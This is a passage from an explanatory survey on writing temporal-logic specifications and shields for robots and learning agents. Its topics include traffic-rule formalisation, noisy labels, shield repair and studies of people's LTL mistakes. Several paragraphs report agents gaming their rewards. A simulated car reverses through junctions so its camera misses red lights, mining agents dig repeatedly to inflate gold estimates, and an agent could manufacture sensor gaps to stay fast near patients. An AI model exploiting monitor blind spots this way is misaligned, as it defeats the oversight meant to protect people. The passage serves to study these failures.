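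Even the six rules needed a good deal of interpretation:

| Wording or idea in the law | What the researchers used |
|---|---|
| Overtaking | Passing another vehicle, following a court ruling. An earlier formalisation had also required a lane change and a return. |
| A "substantially higher" speed | At least 10 km/h faster, which a court had set as the minimum for trucks |
| Dense traffic | At least 8 other vehicles within 20 metres |
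| Being overtaken | Having a vehicle on the left within 3 metres |
| Not increasing speed | Not accelerating by more than 0.5 m/s² |
| Moving back to the right "as soon as possible" | Not moving back before there is a safe distance |

The ban on passing on the right shows how exceptions accumulate. With the brackets written out, its premise is

¬diverging_lane ∧ ¬acceleration_lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built_up ∨ motorway)

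The law also lets drivers in a deceleration lane overtake "at a moderate speed" when the main traffic is slow or stationary, but the formula has no term for this.

Esterle and colleagues found two traffic rules that contradict each other, a problem that translating them into logic can't fix. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let cars from that lane merge in turn. The regulations don't make this zipper merge an exception to the right of way, and drivers often share the blame for accidents during such a merge. The researchers concluded that lawmakers should clarify the text.

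Esterle and colleagues then checked the formulas against recordings of real drivers in Germany and China. About one lane change in four left too little distance to the car behind. Drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8% of the time in the German recordings and 4% in the Chinese ones. These rates were much higher than in an earlier study, a difference the researchers attributed to the one-second reaction time they included in the safe distance. The recordings don't show whether so many drivers broke the law or the formula was too strict. But a rule that nearly everyone breaks is probably wrong, and the researchers found and corrected errors in their propositions this way.

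Using only a few hard rules keeps the formulas short, but an engineer still has to make most of the decisions. The rule on following distance, for example, is about as simple as a formula can be, a single proposition that must always be true. All the difficulty is in computing that proposition, which depends on braking force, road surface and reaction time.

### Requirements that do not fit into a formula

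Esterle and colleagues weakened "as soon as possible" because the duty to move back to the right has several exceptions. Even without exceptions, the phrase is hard to formalise because a formula is true or false of a single trace. If a car returns to its lane at step 7, it has returned as soon as possible if step 7 was the earliest safe moment, but too late if step 5 was. The trace can be the same in both cases because it doesn't record what else the driver could have done.

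Liu and colleagues used the reward to make the agent satisfy the formula "as soon as possible". The agent receives the robustness value until it satisfies the formula, and a large constant at every step from then on. In a ten-step episode, an agent that succeeds at step 5 collects the constant six times, and one that succeeds at step 7 collects it four times. The scheme assumes that the agent can keep satisfying the formula once it has succeeded. With this reward, the agent found fast enough trajectories in up to 97% of test cases. But the formula itself doesn't include "as soon as possible", so a monitor that has only the formula can't check it.

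The German rule against driving too slowly "without good reason" has a similar problem. An engineer can list some good reasons, such as a traffic jam or a burst tyre, but a list turns an open-ended exception into a fixed one.

Other limits come from the choice of logic. *TR2MTL (2024)*, a system that uses a language model to formalise traffic rules, avoids LTL because it is unsuitable for durations. The hospital robot's rule counts steps instead, which works for a window of two. A ten-minute limit with half-second steps would need 1,200 steps, and its meaning would change if the step length changed. Traffic rules also involve space, and *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) develops a separate spatial logic for this. It also suggests running the formalised rules in parallel to find conflicts.

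Plain propositions also can't tell individuals apart. If one visitor leaves just as another arrives, *person* stays true. To write "warn each visitor once", the engineer would need a separate proposition for every visitor. *Do It for HER* (2026) specifies rewards in first-order temporal logic, which can refer to objects and their properties inside the formula. It criticises earlier methods for treating the labelling function as a black box.

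### When the labels are wrong

Most research takes the labelling function as given. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, note that much of the literature assumes that someone supplies the temporal specification and that the agent can observe the propositions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, found that the vast majority of work on structured task specifications in deep reinforcement learning ignores labelling errors.

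Small detection errors can keep a monitor from catching violations of a temporal formula. Suppose the hospital robot's detector misses the person at every third step, so the recorded trace is {person}; {person}; {}; {person}; {person}; {}; and so on. Each gap looks as if the person has left, which immediately satisfies slow W ¬person, and every window of two steps contains a gap. The robot can drive past at full speed the whole time, and the monitor will never report a violation.

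False alarms are also common when the event is rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, describe an office grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a machine. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the cells, it would correctly detect a machine 198 times and raise 106 false alarms. So when it reports a machine, there is only a 65% chance that one is there.

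An agent can allow for such errors by keeping a probability for each state of its automaton instead of assuming it knows the state. Li and colleagues found that the obvious way of doing so can give wrong estimates. In their example, a mining robot can't reliably tell gold from pyrite and gives one cell a 30% chance of containing gold. If the robot treats each dig there as independent evidence, its estimate that it has found gold rises to 51% after two digs and 83% after five. The true chance stays at 30%, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. Trained agents exploited the mistake by digging repeatedly in the same spot. The hospital has the same problem if its detector doesn't recognise people in wheelchairs, because it will miss the same person however many times it looks.

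In another test by Li and colleagues, a simulated car had only a forward-facing camera and received a penalty for running a red light. When the agent tracked the task using single yes-or-no guesses about the light, it often learned to reverse through the junction so that the camera couldn't see the colour. The formal rule was right, but the agent's own labels didn't record the violation. A designer is unlikely to list this kind of route to harm.

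Their best method trained a neural network to estimate the automaton state directly from the whole history. Agents that used it did about as well as agents with perfect labels. But the network needed correct labels for about 2,000 training episodes, and the agents received the true reward during training. The researchers also tried GPT-4o as a labeller on the traffic task, without special training, and it was nearly as good as a purpose-built model.

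In *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021) penalised low confidence. Their agent lost some reward whenever it met a condition that the detector recognised with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. When it could satisfy the specification by visiting either of two corners, it chose the one that the detector recognised reliably. This preference is sensible for things the agent is supposed to do, but a prohibition can create the opposite incentive, as it did for the car, because an agent may do better where the detector misses violations.

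Parac and colleagues went further by learning the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their method draws several possible traces from each uncertain one and looks for a simple machine that explains most of them. When each detection had a 90% chance of being right, the method solved all three office tasks. At 80%, it handled visiting three places in order, did worse with four and failed badly with five. Five detections that are each 80% reliable are all right only about a third of the time. Treating every proposition above a fixed probability as true depended heavily on the cut-off. At 80% confidence, a cut-off of 0.7 worked, but 0.9 rejected every detection and the agent learned nothing.

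*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) starts from a shield that would be correct if the agent always knew the true state. It then uses labelled data to estimate how often the perception system confuses one state with another, giving each error rate as a range instead of a single figure. If a detector missed 2 of 100 people in testing, for example, a standard 95% interval for its true miss rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The shield tracks every belief about the true state that fits these ranges and allows an action only if it is probably safe under all of those beliefs.

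In four case studies, this approach improved safety over existing methods. The guarantee holds only if the real error rates lie within the ranges, and they may not once the lighting changes or patients start wearing masks. The guaranteed version was also too slow for the largest models. A faster version based on sampling could handle larger ones, but it gave no guarantee.

### Why "harmful" only moves the problem

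An engineer could avoid most of these decisions by writing G ¬harmful. This short formula expresses exactly what the hospital wants, but what counts as harm now depends on the labelling function. If two teams train different classifiers for *harmful*, their specifications differ even though their formulas are identical.

A proposition is also supposed to describe a single step, but harm often can't be identified from one step. If the robot delivers the wrong medicine, the step at which it hands over the parcel looks normal, and the patient falls ill hours later. Deception is even harder to identify, because whether a statement deceives someone depends on what the agent had evidence for earlier, what it left out and what the listener came to believe. A classifier that is given only the current sentence doesn't have this information.

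Engineers can replace such a word with something narrower that a program can check. For example, Elkoussy and Perez's rule that names must come from tool output catches invented names, but not a misleading summary made up of real ones. Alternatively, engineers can ask people or a language model to label examples of harm. This may work well, but then the labels contain most of the specification, and the formula adds only the timing.

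Newer systems automate even the choice of propositions. In *RM-VLM* (2026), a language model takes a task description, generates propositions and builds a reward machine from them. A vision-language model then labels each image, and the method allows for labelling mistakes. This saves a lot of work, but someone still has to check whether the language model chose the right propositions. Dewidar and Umili train a neural network to learn the symbols and the automaton together from the rewards in past episodes. They had to give it the correct number of symbols, which was five in their experiments. More importantly, the rewards had to be right already. The method can help an agent learn a task that someone can score, but it can't identify harms that the reward leaves out.

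### When the environment breaks an assumption

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) studies shields whose environment assumptions turn out to be false. The shields are specified in GR(1), a restricted form of LTL in which the system must meet certain guarantees if certain assumptions about the environment hold. This restriction makes shields much faster to compute than with full LTL.

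One of their examples is a pump in a mine. It has to run when the water is high, but it must be off when there is methane, because it could cause an explosion:

- G(highwater → X pump)
- G(methane → X ¬pump)

The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the pump has to be both on and off at the next step, and the original shield has no correct action to choose.

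The system checks for broken assumptions while the agent runs. When it finds one, it pauses the agent, and a learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what just happened. A second program checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees. If it can't, the learning program weakens the guarantees too, and the system computes a new shield. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when there is no methane.

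The researchers trained agents under the original assumption and then tested them in a mine where that assumption could fail. In the table, success means meeting the repaired guarantees, and a reward closer to zero is better.

| Controller | Success in training | Success in the test | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Agent with a shield for both original rules | 100% | 0% | −747 |
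| Agent with the self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

In Seaquest, the shield's rules were based on oxygen falling by one unit per step under water. In the test, oxygen began to fall twice as fast once it reached a certain level. Shields built on the old assumption failed almost every time, while the self-repairing shield always kept the submarine supplied with oxygen. It dropped some goals that required reaching certain depths but kept the oxygen rule intact. Its average score was 59, compared with 76 for a shield built from the repaired rules in advance. Two standard safe-training methods also avoided running out of oxygen, but they were so cautious that they scored only about 20.

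These are good results, but they come from two small examples, each with one assumption that the researchers chose to break. The method needs a finite set of discrete states, and repairs can be slow when the specification is large. Designers who don't know the environment's transition probabilities well can also allow for this beforehand. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that use ranges of probabilities estimated from samples and guard against the worst case within those ranges.

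A repaired guarantee is never stricter than the original, so the new shield may allow runs that the engineer meant to forbid. In the mine, the repair put the risk of explosion ahead of the risk of flooding. That is probably right, but a mine operator might want to judge which danger is worse. For the hospital robot on a wet floor, a repair could extend the window from two steps to three. The shield would work again, but the robot would have an extra half second at full speed near a patient. The system also checks for broken assumptions using the same propositions as the shield, so it would not register a patient whom the detector misses.

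## What mistakes do people make when they write temporal logic?

Once the hospital's engineer has settled the propositions, thresholds and time window, they still have to translate the rule into a formula. People often get this step wrong, even when the sentence is about a single coloured light. Much of the evidence comes from a group at Brown University. Two of its members began to wonder how common such mistakes were after a speaker at a robot planning talk made one in a short introduction to LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although many of them knew some LTL.

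### Reading, writing and judging traces

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) used three kinds of question. Reading questions gave a formula and asked what it meant in English. Writing questions gave an English sentence and asked for a formula. The third kind gave a formula and a trace and asked whether the trace satisfied the formula.

Ninety students on an applied logic course took part in the first round in spring 2020. They answered questions on reading and writing temporal logic and wrote new ones for each other. A program favoured the questions that produced the most disagreement, and the researchers built the later rounds from the most revealing ones. Most of the later questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

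| Round | Participants | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (2021) | 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 3 (2021) | 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 4 (2022) | 11 students | 24% | 47% |

The students in round 4 explained their reasoning aloud, which helped separate slips from misunderstandings. Of the researchers in round 3, 22 worked at least partly in formal methods, the field that LTL comes from. Each researcher in that round wrote only two formulas, so their 28% error rate amounts to about 16 wrong formulas out of 58.

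In every round, participants made mistakes about twice as often when writing formulas as when reading them. This is a problem for anyone who relies on specifications, because someone has to write them. The participants had no tool for testing what their formulas meant, and such a tool might have caught some of the errors.

### The missing "always"

The most common writing mistake was to leave out G. A formula is evaluated at step 0, so without G it may constrain only the start of the run. The researchers found this mistake in 47 answers in round 2, 7 in round 3 and 10 in round 4. In every round, at least one answer to each writing question contained it.

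For the hospital robot, the mistake produces

person → F[0,2](slow W ¬person)

In the trace {}; {person}; {person}; {person}; {person}, the robot never slows down. Nobody is near at step 0, so the "if" part is false and the whole formula is true, whatever happens later. A shield built from this formula would let the robot speed past anyone who wasn't already there when the run began.

Some participants kept the outer G but left out an inner one, writing G(x → y) where they needed G(x → G y). The version of the robot's rule that omits staying slow, G(person → F[0,2] slow), has a similar mistake. It requires the robot to be slow at one moment, when it should require the robot to stay slow for a period of time.

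Some mistakes may come from English, which often leaves "always" unsaid. *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, by Gordon, gives the example "The door will open when you approach", which can describe what happens every time or on one particular occasion. Gordon linked 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes in rounds 3 and 4, and 12 of the students' 25, to the way English expresses time. Of those 24 mistakes, 18 confused "every time" with "this once". Gordon classified the answers without a second rater and had only the written record, so some of the mistakes may have been plain slips.

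### Two misreadings of "until"

Many participants thought that x U y doesn't require y to happen, and so read U as if it were W. On the reading questions, half of the students in round 2, nine of the eleven in round 4 and two of the researchers made this mistake.

An engineer who reads U this way might write the robot's rule as G(person → F[0,2](slow U ¬person)). In the trace {person}; {person, slow}; {person, slow}, the robot slows down in time and stays slow, as the hospital wants. But the formula is false because the person is still there when the run ends. An agent trained on this formula would have a reason to drive away from any patient who sat down next to it.

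There is less evidence that people make this mistake when writing, since only two written formulas contained it. But none of the five sentences in rounds 3 and 4 called for a weak until, so participants had little chance to choose the wrong until.

The other misreading is that x has to stop when y starts. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues illustrate this in *Eventually, Understanding* with a robot whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination. Most people would take this to mean that the motor then switches off, but *on* U *destination* allows it to keep running. The hospital's engineer could likewise believe that slow W ¬person makes the robot speed up again after the person leaves, but a robot that moves slowly all day also satisfies the rule.

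Some participants added operators that didn't belong. A common example was G red U ¬red, which looks like "always red until not red". Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but by their own definition of U it is equivalent to ¬red, so it is true whenever the light is off at step 0. In that case the right side holds immediately, and the left side doesn't have to hold at any step. If the light is on at step 0, the left side requires it to stay on forever, so the right side can never become true.

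### The right condition at the wrong step

In English, "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset" describes two events in order. In LTL, "and" joins two statements about the same step. One researcher had to write that the red light is on in exactly one state and wrote

¬red U (red ∧ G ¬red)

This formula requires the light to be both on and off at the step where it comes on. The correct version, ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), has an X before the G, so the light only has to be off from the next step onward. Other participants made the same mistake with "if", assuming the "then" part applied to the following step.

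Suppose the hospital's engineer wants the robot to be slow from the step after a person appears, and writes G(person → (slow W ¬person)). The trace {person}; {person, slow}; {person, slow}; {} is what the engineer wants, but it violates the formula at step 0, because the robot wasn't already slow when the person appeared. To enforce this formula, a shield would have to keep the robot slow wherever someone might appear.

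A subtler error with the same sentence was to write

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

This formula is true if the light is on at some step and off at every later step, but it doesn't limit how often the light is on before that. The people who wrote it seem to have assumed that F picks out the first step when the light is on. Four of the researchers' answers had this problem, and Greenman and colleagues also found the assumption in a published robotics paper. If the hospital wanted its robot to chime exactly once per delivery, a formula like this would let it chime repeatedly as long as it eventually stopped.

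The names of operators can mislead too. Some students used a modelling language in which "next" was called *after*. They wrote *Red after (not Red)*, as one might in English, to say that the light goes off after being on. In that language, *after* applied only to what followed it, so the language silently inserted an "and" between *Red* and *after*, which produced a valid formula with a different meaning. The board responsible for Alloy, on which this language was based, agreed to make such formulas produce an error message. The researchers also renamed the operator *next_state* for their fourth round.

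### When runs end

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, the follow-up study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, tested people on finite traces as well as ordinary LTL. It collected more than 3,000 responses in five surveys over three years. The first three groups in the table answered questions comparing finite with infinite traces, while the two embedded-systems surveys covered only ordinary LTL.

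| Group | People | Wrong when judging traces | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of autonomous agents, 2023 | 22 | 1.9% | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Students of autonomous agents, 2024 | 18 | 2.8% | 16.0% | 25.0% |
| Attendees of a symposium on LTLf, and some colleagues | 24 | 8.3% | 19.8% | 33.7% |
| Embedded-systems students before their LTL lecture | 31 | 27.2% | 48.4% | 66.1% |
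| Embedded-systems students after the lecture | 24 | 19.9% | 39.2% | 63.3% |

Writing was the hardest task for every group. The symposium brought together leading researchers on temporal logic, yet a third of the formulas they wrote were wrong. But the organisers gave them 15 minutes at first, the survey didn't explain how finite traces work, and only eleven said they knew LTLf in particular. The students of autonomous agents had just had a lecture on it. The table therefore shows that experts also make mistakes when they are in a hurry, not that they understood less than the students.

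Many of the new errors concerned the length of the trace. Four people who were asked to describe red ∧ ¬X blue answered that the second step must not be blue, which assumes that there is a second step. With the strong next, X blue is false at the last step, so a single red step satisfies the formula. Others made the opposite mistake when they wrote a formula for a blue light that is on at the first step, off at the second and alternates from then on. They used the weak next throughout, so their formula accepted a trace that stopped after one step, although the sentence required at least two.

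The robot's rule fails on the trace {}; {person} if its window uses the strong next. During training, the agent would then fail whenever someone walked up just before the end of an episode, unless it was already moving slowly. If it could tell that the end was near, it might learn to move slowly through the last few steps of every episode, for reasons unrelated to safety.

The follow-up also found a mistake about "next" that mainly affects beginners. They read X X X red as "red for the next three steps", but it means only that the light is red three steps from now. When embedded-systems students were asked to forbid the red light from staying on for three steps in a row, eleven answers were G ¬X X X red, which bans red entirely from the fourth step onwards.

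### Mistakes that fit no pattern

A list of common mistakes is useful for teaching and for automatic warnings, but it doesn't cover every mistake. The follow-up left 96 of the wrong answers unclassified because they contained several mistakes or made too little sense.

Killich, Vehlken and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs*, tried to automate the search for common mistakes. They collected pairs of wrong and correct student formulas and had a language model propose small repairs, such as swapping the two sides of an "if". A program then checked how many of the wrong formulas each repair fixed. For ordinary logic without time, the repairs explained 84% of 6,106 pairs. For computation tree logic, a temporal logic that can also describe the different ways a run might continue, they explained only 36% of 7,210 pairs.

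The figure for LTL could be different, but if it is similar, most wrong temporal formulas have errors that no short list of repairs would fix.

### Does training help?

The autonomous-agents class of 2023 had the best result in these studies, answering 92% of the LTL questions correctly. The students did the questions as homework after one lecture on LTL. The embedded-systems students took almost the same test, also after one lecture, and their results work out to 64% correct.

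The amount of teaching can't explain much of this gap. The agents course was an elective for final-year and master's students that covered temporal logic throughout, so it probably attracted students with more background and interest. The embedded-systems course spent little time on the subject, and its students got credit just for taking part.

The 92% also includes the easier questions about traces. On the finite-trace test, the same class got about 86% of all answers right but only 79% of the written formulas, so its success rate at writing ordinary LTL may have been below 92%. The embedded-systems students' writing error rate fell only from 66% to 63% after the lecture, although the second test was harder.

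The Brown group has since turned its list of misconceptions into an online tutor. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, reports that about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions by April 2025 and got 530 (23.44%) wrong. The missing "always" was again the most common cause, at 28.68% of the mistakes, followed by reading a formula as stronger than it is (23.58%) and confusing F, G and U (19.25%).

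These figures support the earlier findings but aren't independent of them. The tutor is multiple-choice, and its software creates the wrong options from the known misconceptions. It also gives learners more questions on whatever they got wrong before. We can infer little about writing formulas from the 23.44%, since choosing a formula from a list is easier than writing one.

Immediate feedback helps people who write their own formulas. In *Right or Wrong*, Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024) studied more than 93,000 submissions to a website where beginners practise Alloy. The site compares each submission with a hidden correct answer and shows a situation where the two disagree, if there is one. On one set of LTL exercises, about a file system's trash can, learners got 41% right on the first try and 81% eventually. On a harder set, about a train station, the figures were 23% and 61%.

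Only 24% of all LTL submissions were correct. This number isn't comparable with the Brown error rates, because it includes repeated attempts at the same exercise and formulas that didn't compile. It also misses some of the most typical mistakes, because Jovanovic and Sullivan sorted submissions by the operators they contained and didn't count an answer with no temporal operator as LTL. For example, one exercise asked learners to say that a protected file is never in the trash, and a common wrong answer was excluded because it left out "always".

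An engineer writing a specification for a new robot has no correct answer to check it against. A tool can still show example runs, but the engineer has to decide whether each one is acceptable.

### What about working engineers?

Almost all of these participants were students or researchers, and most of the questions were about coloured lights or a toy locomotive. Working engineers have colleagues, tools and real test runs, so they might make fewer mistakes. But the hospital robot's rule is more complicated than most of the formulas in the tests, and industrial rules can be far longer.

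The closest study of people in industry tested how well they read requirements. In *Systematic adaptation and investigation of the understandability of a formal pattern language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues (2024) recruited computer scientists and requirements engineers, partly through contacts at a car manufacturer. Participants read requirements in a restricted form of English in which every sentence has an exact formal meaning. For each of 17 sentence types, they decided which of four timing diagrams met the requirement.

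Their intuition matched the formal meaning in most of the cases that matter in practice. Training in logic helped, but some unusual cases misled even people who had it. One difficult phrase was "holds after at most", as in "if R holds, then S holds after at most 2 seconds". A reader could think S must stay true from then on, but formally S only has to be true for a moment. In the same language, the phrase did mean "from then on" when the sentence had no "if". Henkel and colleagues had introduced this inconsistency by accident, but they noticed it before the experiment and left it in to see how people would read it.

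The hospital's engineer could easily choose such a sentence: "if a person is near, then the robot is slow after at most two steps". It sounds like the intended rule, but the robot can formally satisfy it by being slow for only one step in every three while a person is near.

There is little evidence on how well engineers write specifications themselves. *Specifying Industrial System Requirements using Specification Patterns*, an industrial case study, notes that experts in formal methods wrote the specifications in earlier studies of these patterns, which are sentence templates. Chechik, Kang and colleagues warn in a research seminar report that the software engineers expected to write specifications may not have enough training. None of these studies measured how often a working engineer turns a real requirement into the wrong formula.

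## How can anyone tell that a formula says what was meant?

An engineer who has written a formula, or received one from a colleague or a program, still has to decide whether it is the right one. Software engineers call this validation, which means checking that the specification describes what people need. It is different from verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification.

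A program could prove that the hospital robot always follows the faulty rule G(person → F[0,2] slow), but the robot could still speed past patients. Verification compares a model of the system with a formula, so a program can do it. Validation compares the formula with what the hospital wants, and writing that down in a form a program could read would produce another formula that someone had to validate.

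*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who holds that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than mistakes in implementing them.

An engineer will usually notice in use that a formula is too strict, but may not notice that one is too weak until the robot does something the formula should have ruled out. To find the weakness by reading the formula, the engineer has to consider all the runs it accepts and look for a bad one.

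### How well people judge a formula by reading it

Researchers often recommend temporal logic as readable. A formula is short and its symbols stand for things like distance and speed, whereas a neural network has millions of numbers with no obvious meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined this claim in *STL*. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, explainable or transparent. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, and none of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. One formula they quote from this literature chooses between two conditions depending on whether a signal z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

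The problem isn't specific to temporal logic. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found that, of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, 128, or 0.7%, had tested their explanations on people. The researchers probably missed some, because they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned something like a user test. But even ten times as many would be only 7%.

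Siu and colleagues then ran the missing test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with an STL specification for the blue team's movements, and had to choose one of three answers:

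- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins the game.
- It is invalid because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid because some plan meets it and still loses.

Suppose a specification requires the blue player to fetch the flag and return in time, but leaves out one of the red players. The blue player might win on most routes that satisfy the specification, but loses on one that runs into that red player, so the specification is invalid.

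On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. Random guessing would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they usually made the dangerous mistake of accepting specifications that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The researchers found a similar but weaker pattern when they reanalysed the Brown group's first study, where participants judged single traces. Right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in that study, except in one group of questions about traces that broke the formula.

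Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. It was higher for correct answers, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. People who knew formal methods tended to score higher. They were also very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Unfamiliar symbols can't explain most of this. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the three formats. The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, although all of them were short compared with what a real robot would need.

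### Does it help to construct runs first?

If people stop at the first good run they imagine, making them work through several might help. Hurley and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tested this with 55 people and a simpler game. A blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications, and this time could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

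A control group just answered the questions. Two other groups had to draw runs on the grid before they answered. They needed three winning runs that met the specification to answer "valid", but only one losing run that met it to answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, a monitor checked each run against the formula and rejected any that broke it.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
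| Drew runs, with a monitor's feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |
| Drew runs, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Hurley and colleagues excluded people who had given up, which left only 13 to 15 in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points. But it gives no evidence that drawing runs helped enough to justify taking twice as long.

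Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. That looks much better than the 45% in the first experiment, but the two figures aren't comparable:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Judgements per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols in each specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
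| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

The runs that participants drew help explain why the exercise did so little. Without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the specification they were meant to satisfy, so many participants had misread the formula. But reading it correctly didn't guarantee a right answer. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with correctly drawn runs. These participants had found winning runs that satisfied the formula and took them as evidence that every such run would win. Three winning runs can't show this, because a single losing run would make the specification invalid.

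One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the robot couldn't get caught while obeying the rules, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for ways a robot could obey the rules and still fail. They also suggest testing whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who do this for a living, are better at it than experts in logic.

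Both experiments used a toy game and a single session, and most participants were new to formal methods. A hospital engineer would know the robot and have more time. But the game had a precise one- or two-sentence definition of winning, while the hospital has no such definition of "does not endanger people".

### Satisfied for the wrong reason

Once an agent has been trained, an engineer can also look at how it satisfies the formula. A run satisfies a formula vacuously if some clause made no difference, most often because the "if" part of a rule never came true. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, by Bacchiani (2026), examines this problem in reinforcement learning. Its main example adds two kinds of square, *act* and *reset*, to the frozen lake task:

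F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

The new clause requires the agent to visit *reset* at some point after any visit to *act*. Bacchiani compares two paths that both reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through *act* and later through *reset*, while the other never visits *act*. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward, so a standard evaluation would rate them equally, even though only the first path shows an agent carrying out the reset.

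A simple way to tell them apart is to replace *reset* with "false", as if resetting were impossible, and check whether each path still satisfies the formula. Since F false can never be true, the last clause becomes G(act → false), which is the same as G ¬act. Bacchiani calls this strengthening, because the new formula is harder to satisfy. The path through *act* now fails, so the reset mattered there, but it made no difference on the other path, which still passes.

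The vacuity score of a policy is the share of its successful runs that also satisfy the strengthened formula. If 60 of a policy's 80 successful runs satisfy it, the score for *reset* is 60/80 = 0.75. A policy that never succeeds has no score, because its failure has to be explained first.

An agent may score high because the environment leaves it no other way to succeed, or because it settled on the vacuous way although others were available. To distinguish these cases, Bacchiani also computes the lowest score that any sufficiently successful policy could achieve. On the lake, the lowest score is 0 because the path through *act* exists.

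The kind of reward affected which path agents learned. Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards and compared each agent with others that had about the same success rate and task reward. Agents that received a single reward for satisfying the formula had vacuity scores 0.24 higher on average than comparable agents, while agents that also received a bonus for progress had scores 0.17 lower. This pattern appeared in only one small environment, though it persisted across changes to the learning algorithm and its settings. In a taxi task, every agent avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit, so none learned to make one.

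Avoiding the trigger may be what the designer wants. If *act* stands for spilling a drink and *reset* for wiping it up, a robot that never spills anything is better than one that cleans up well. But its perfect record doesn't show what it would do after a spill. Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the trigger to occur and, when two agents are otherwise equal, preferring the one that has triggered the clause.

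### A loophole in the hospital robot's rule

The intended rule for the hospital robot, G(person → F[0,2](slow W ¬person)), also accepts runs that the hospital would not want. Consider this trace:

{person}; {}; {person}; {}

The trace satisfies the formula even though the robot never slows down, and it would still satisfy it if the pattern continued for an hour. As with the detector that missed people at every third step, each gap makes slow W ¬person true within the two-step window.

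This time, every label is correct. The person could be a visitor who steps back and forth across the two-metre line while looking for a room number, or there could be several people crossing the corridor one after another. An agent rewarded for speed might also learn to produce the gaps itself by moving out of range at every third step.

This loophole comes from the English rule, which requires the robot to stay slow "until the person has gone" but doesn't specify how long someone has to be away to count as gone. The rule therefore fails to capture what the hospital was worried about. The formula translates it faithfully, so an engineer who compared the two word by word would find nothing wrong.

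The strengthening test does detect this. Replacing *slow* with "false" reduces slow W ¬person to ¬person, so the rule becomes G(person → F[0,2] ¬person), which means that nobody stays near for three steps in a row. The trace above satisfies this stronger rule, so slowing down made no difference. The trace {person}; {person, slow}; {person, slow}; {} violates it, so the robot's slowing down mattered there.

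However, a run through an empty corridor also passes the strengthened rule, as does one in which the robot is slow all day and meets people only briefly. The engineer can use high vacuity scores to find runs to look at, but then has to decide whether those runs are harmless.

One possible repair is to count a person as gone only after three steps in a row without anyone near:

G(person → F[0,2](slow W gone)), where gone = ¬person ∧ N ¬person ∧ N N ¬person

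The weak next, N, allows a run to end soon after the person leaves. The trace with the gaps now fails at step 0. Nobody counts as gone at step 1, because someone is near again at step 2, and the robot isn't slow at any of the three steps where a slow stretch could begin. The repair has a drawback. A shield has no access to future steps, so when a person moves out of range, it has to keep the robot slow for a few more steps in case they come back. Someone also has to justify choosing three steps, and a person who returns after exactly three reopens the loophole.

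### Why weakening a clause and retraining can mislead

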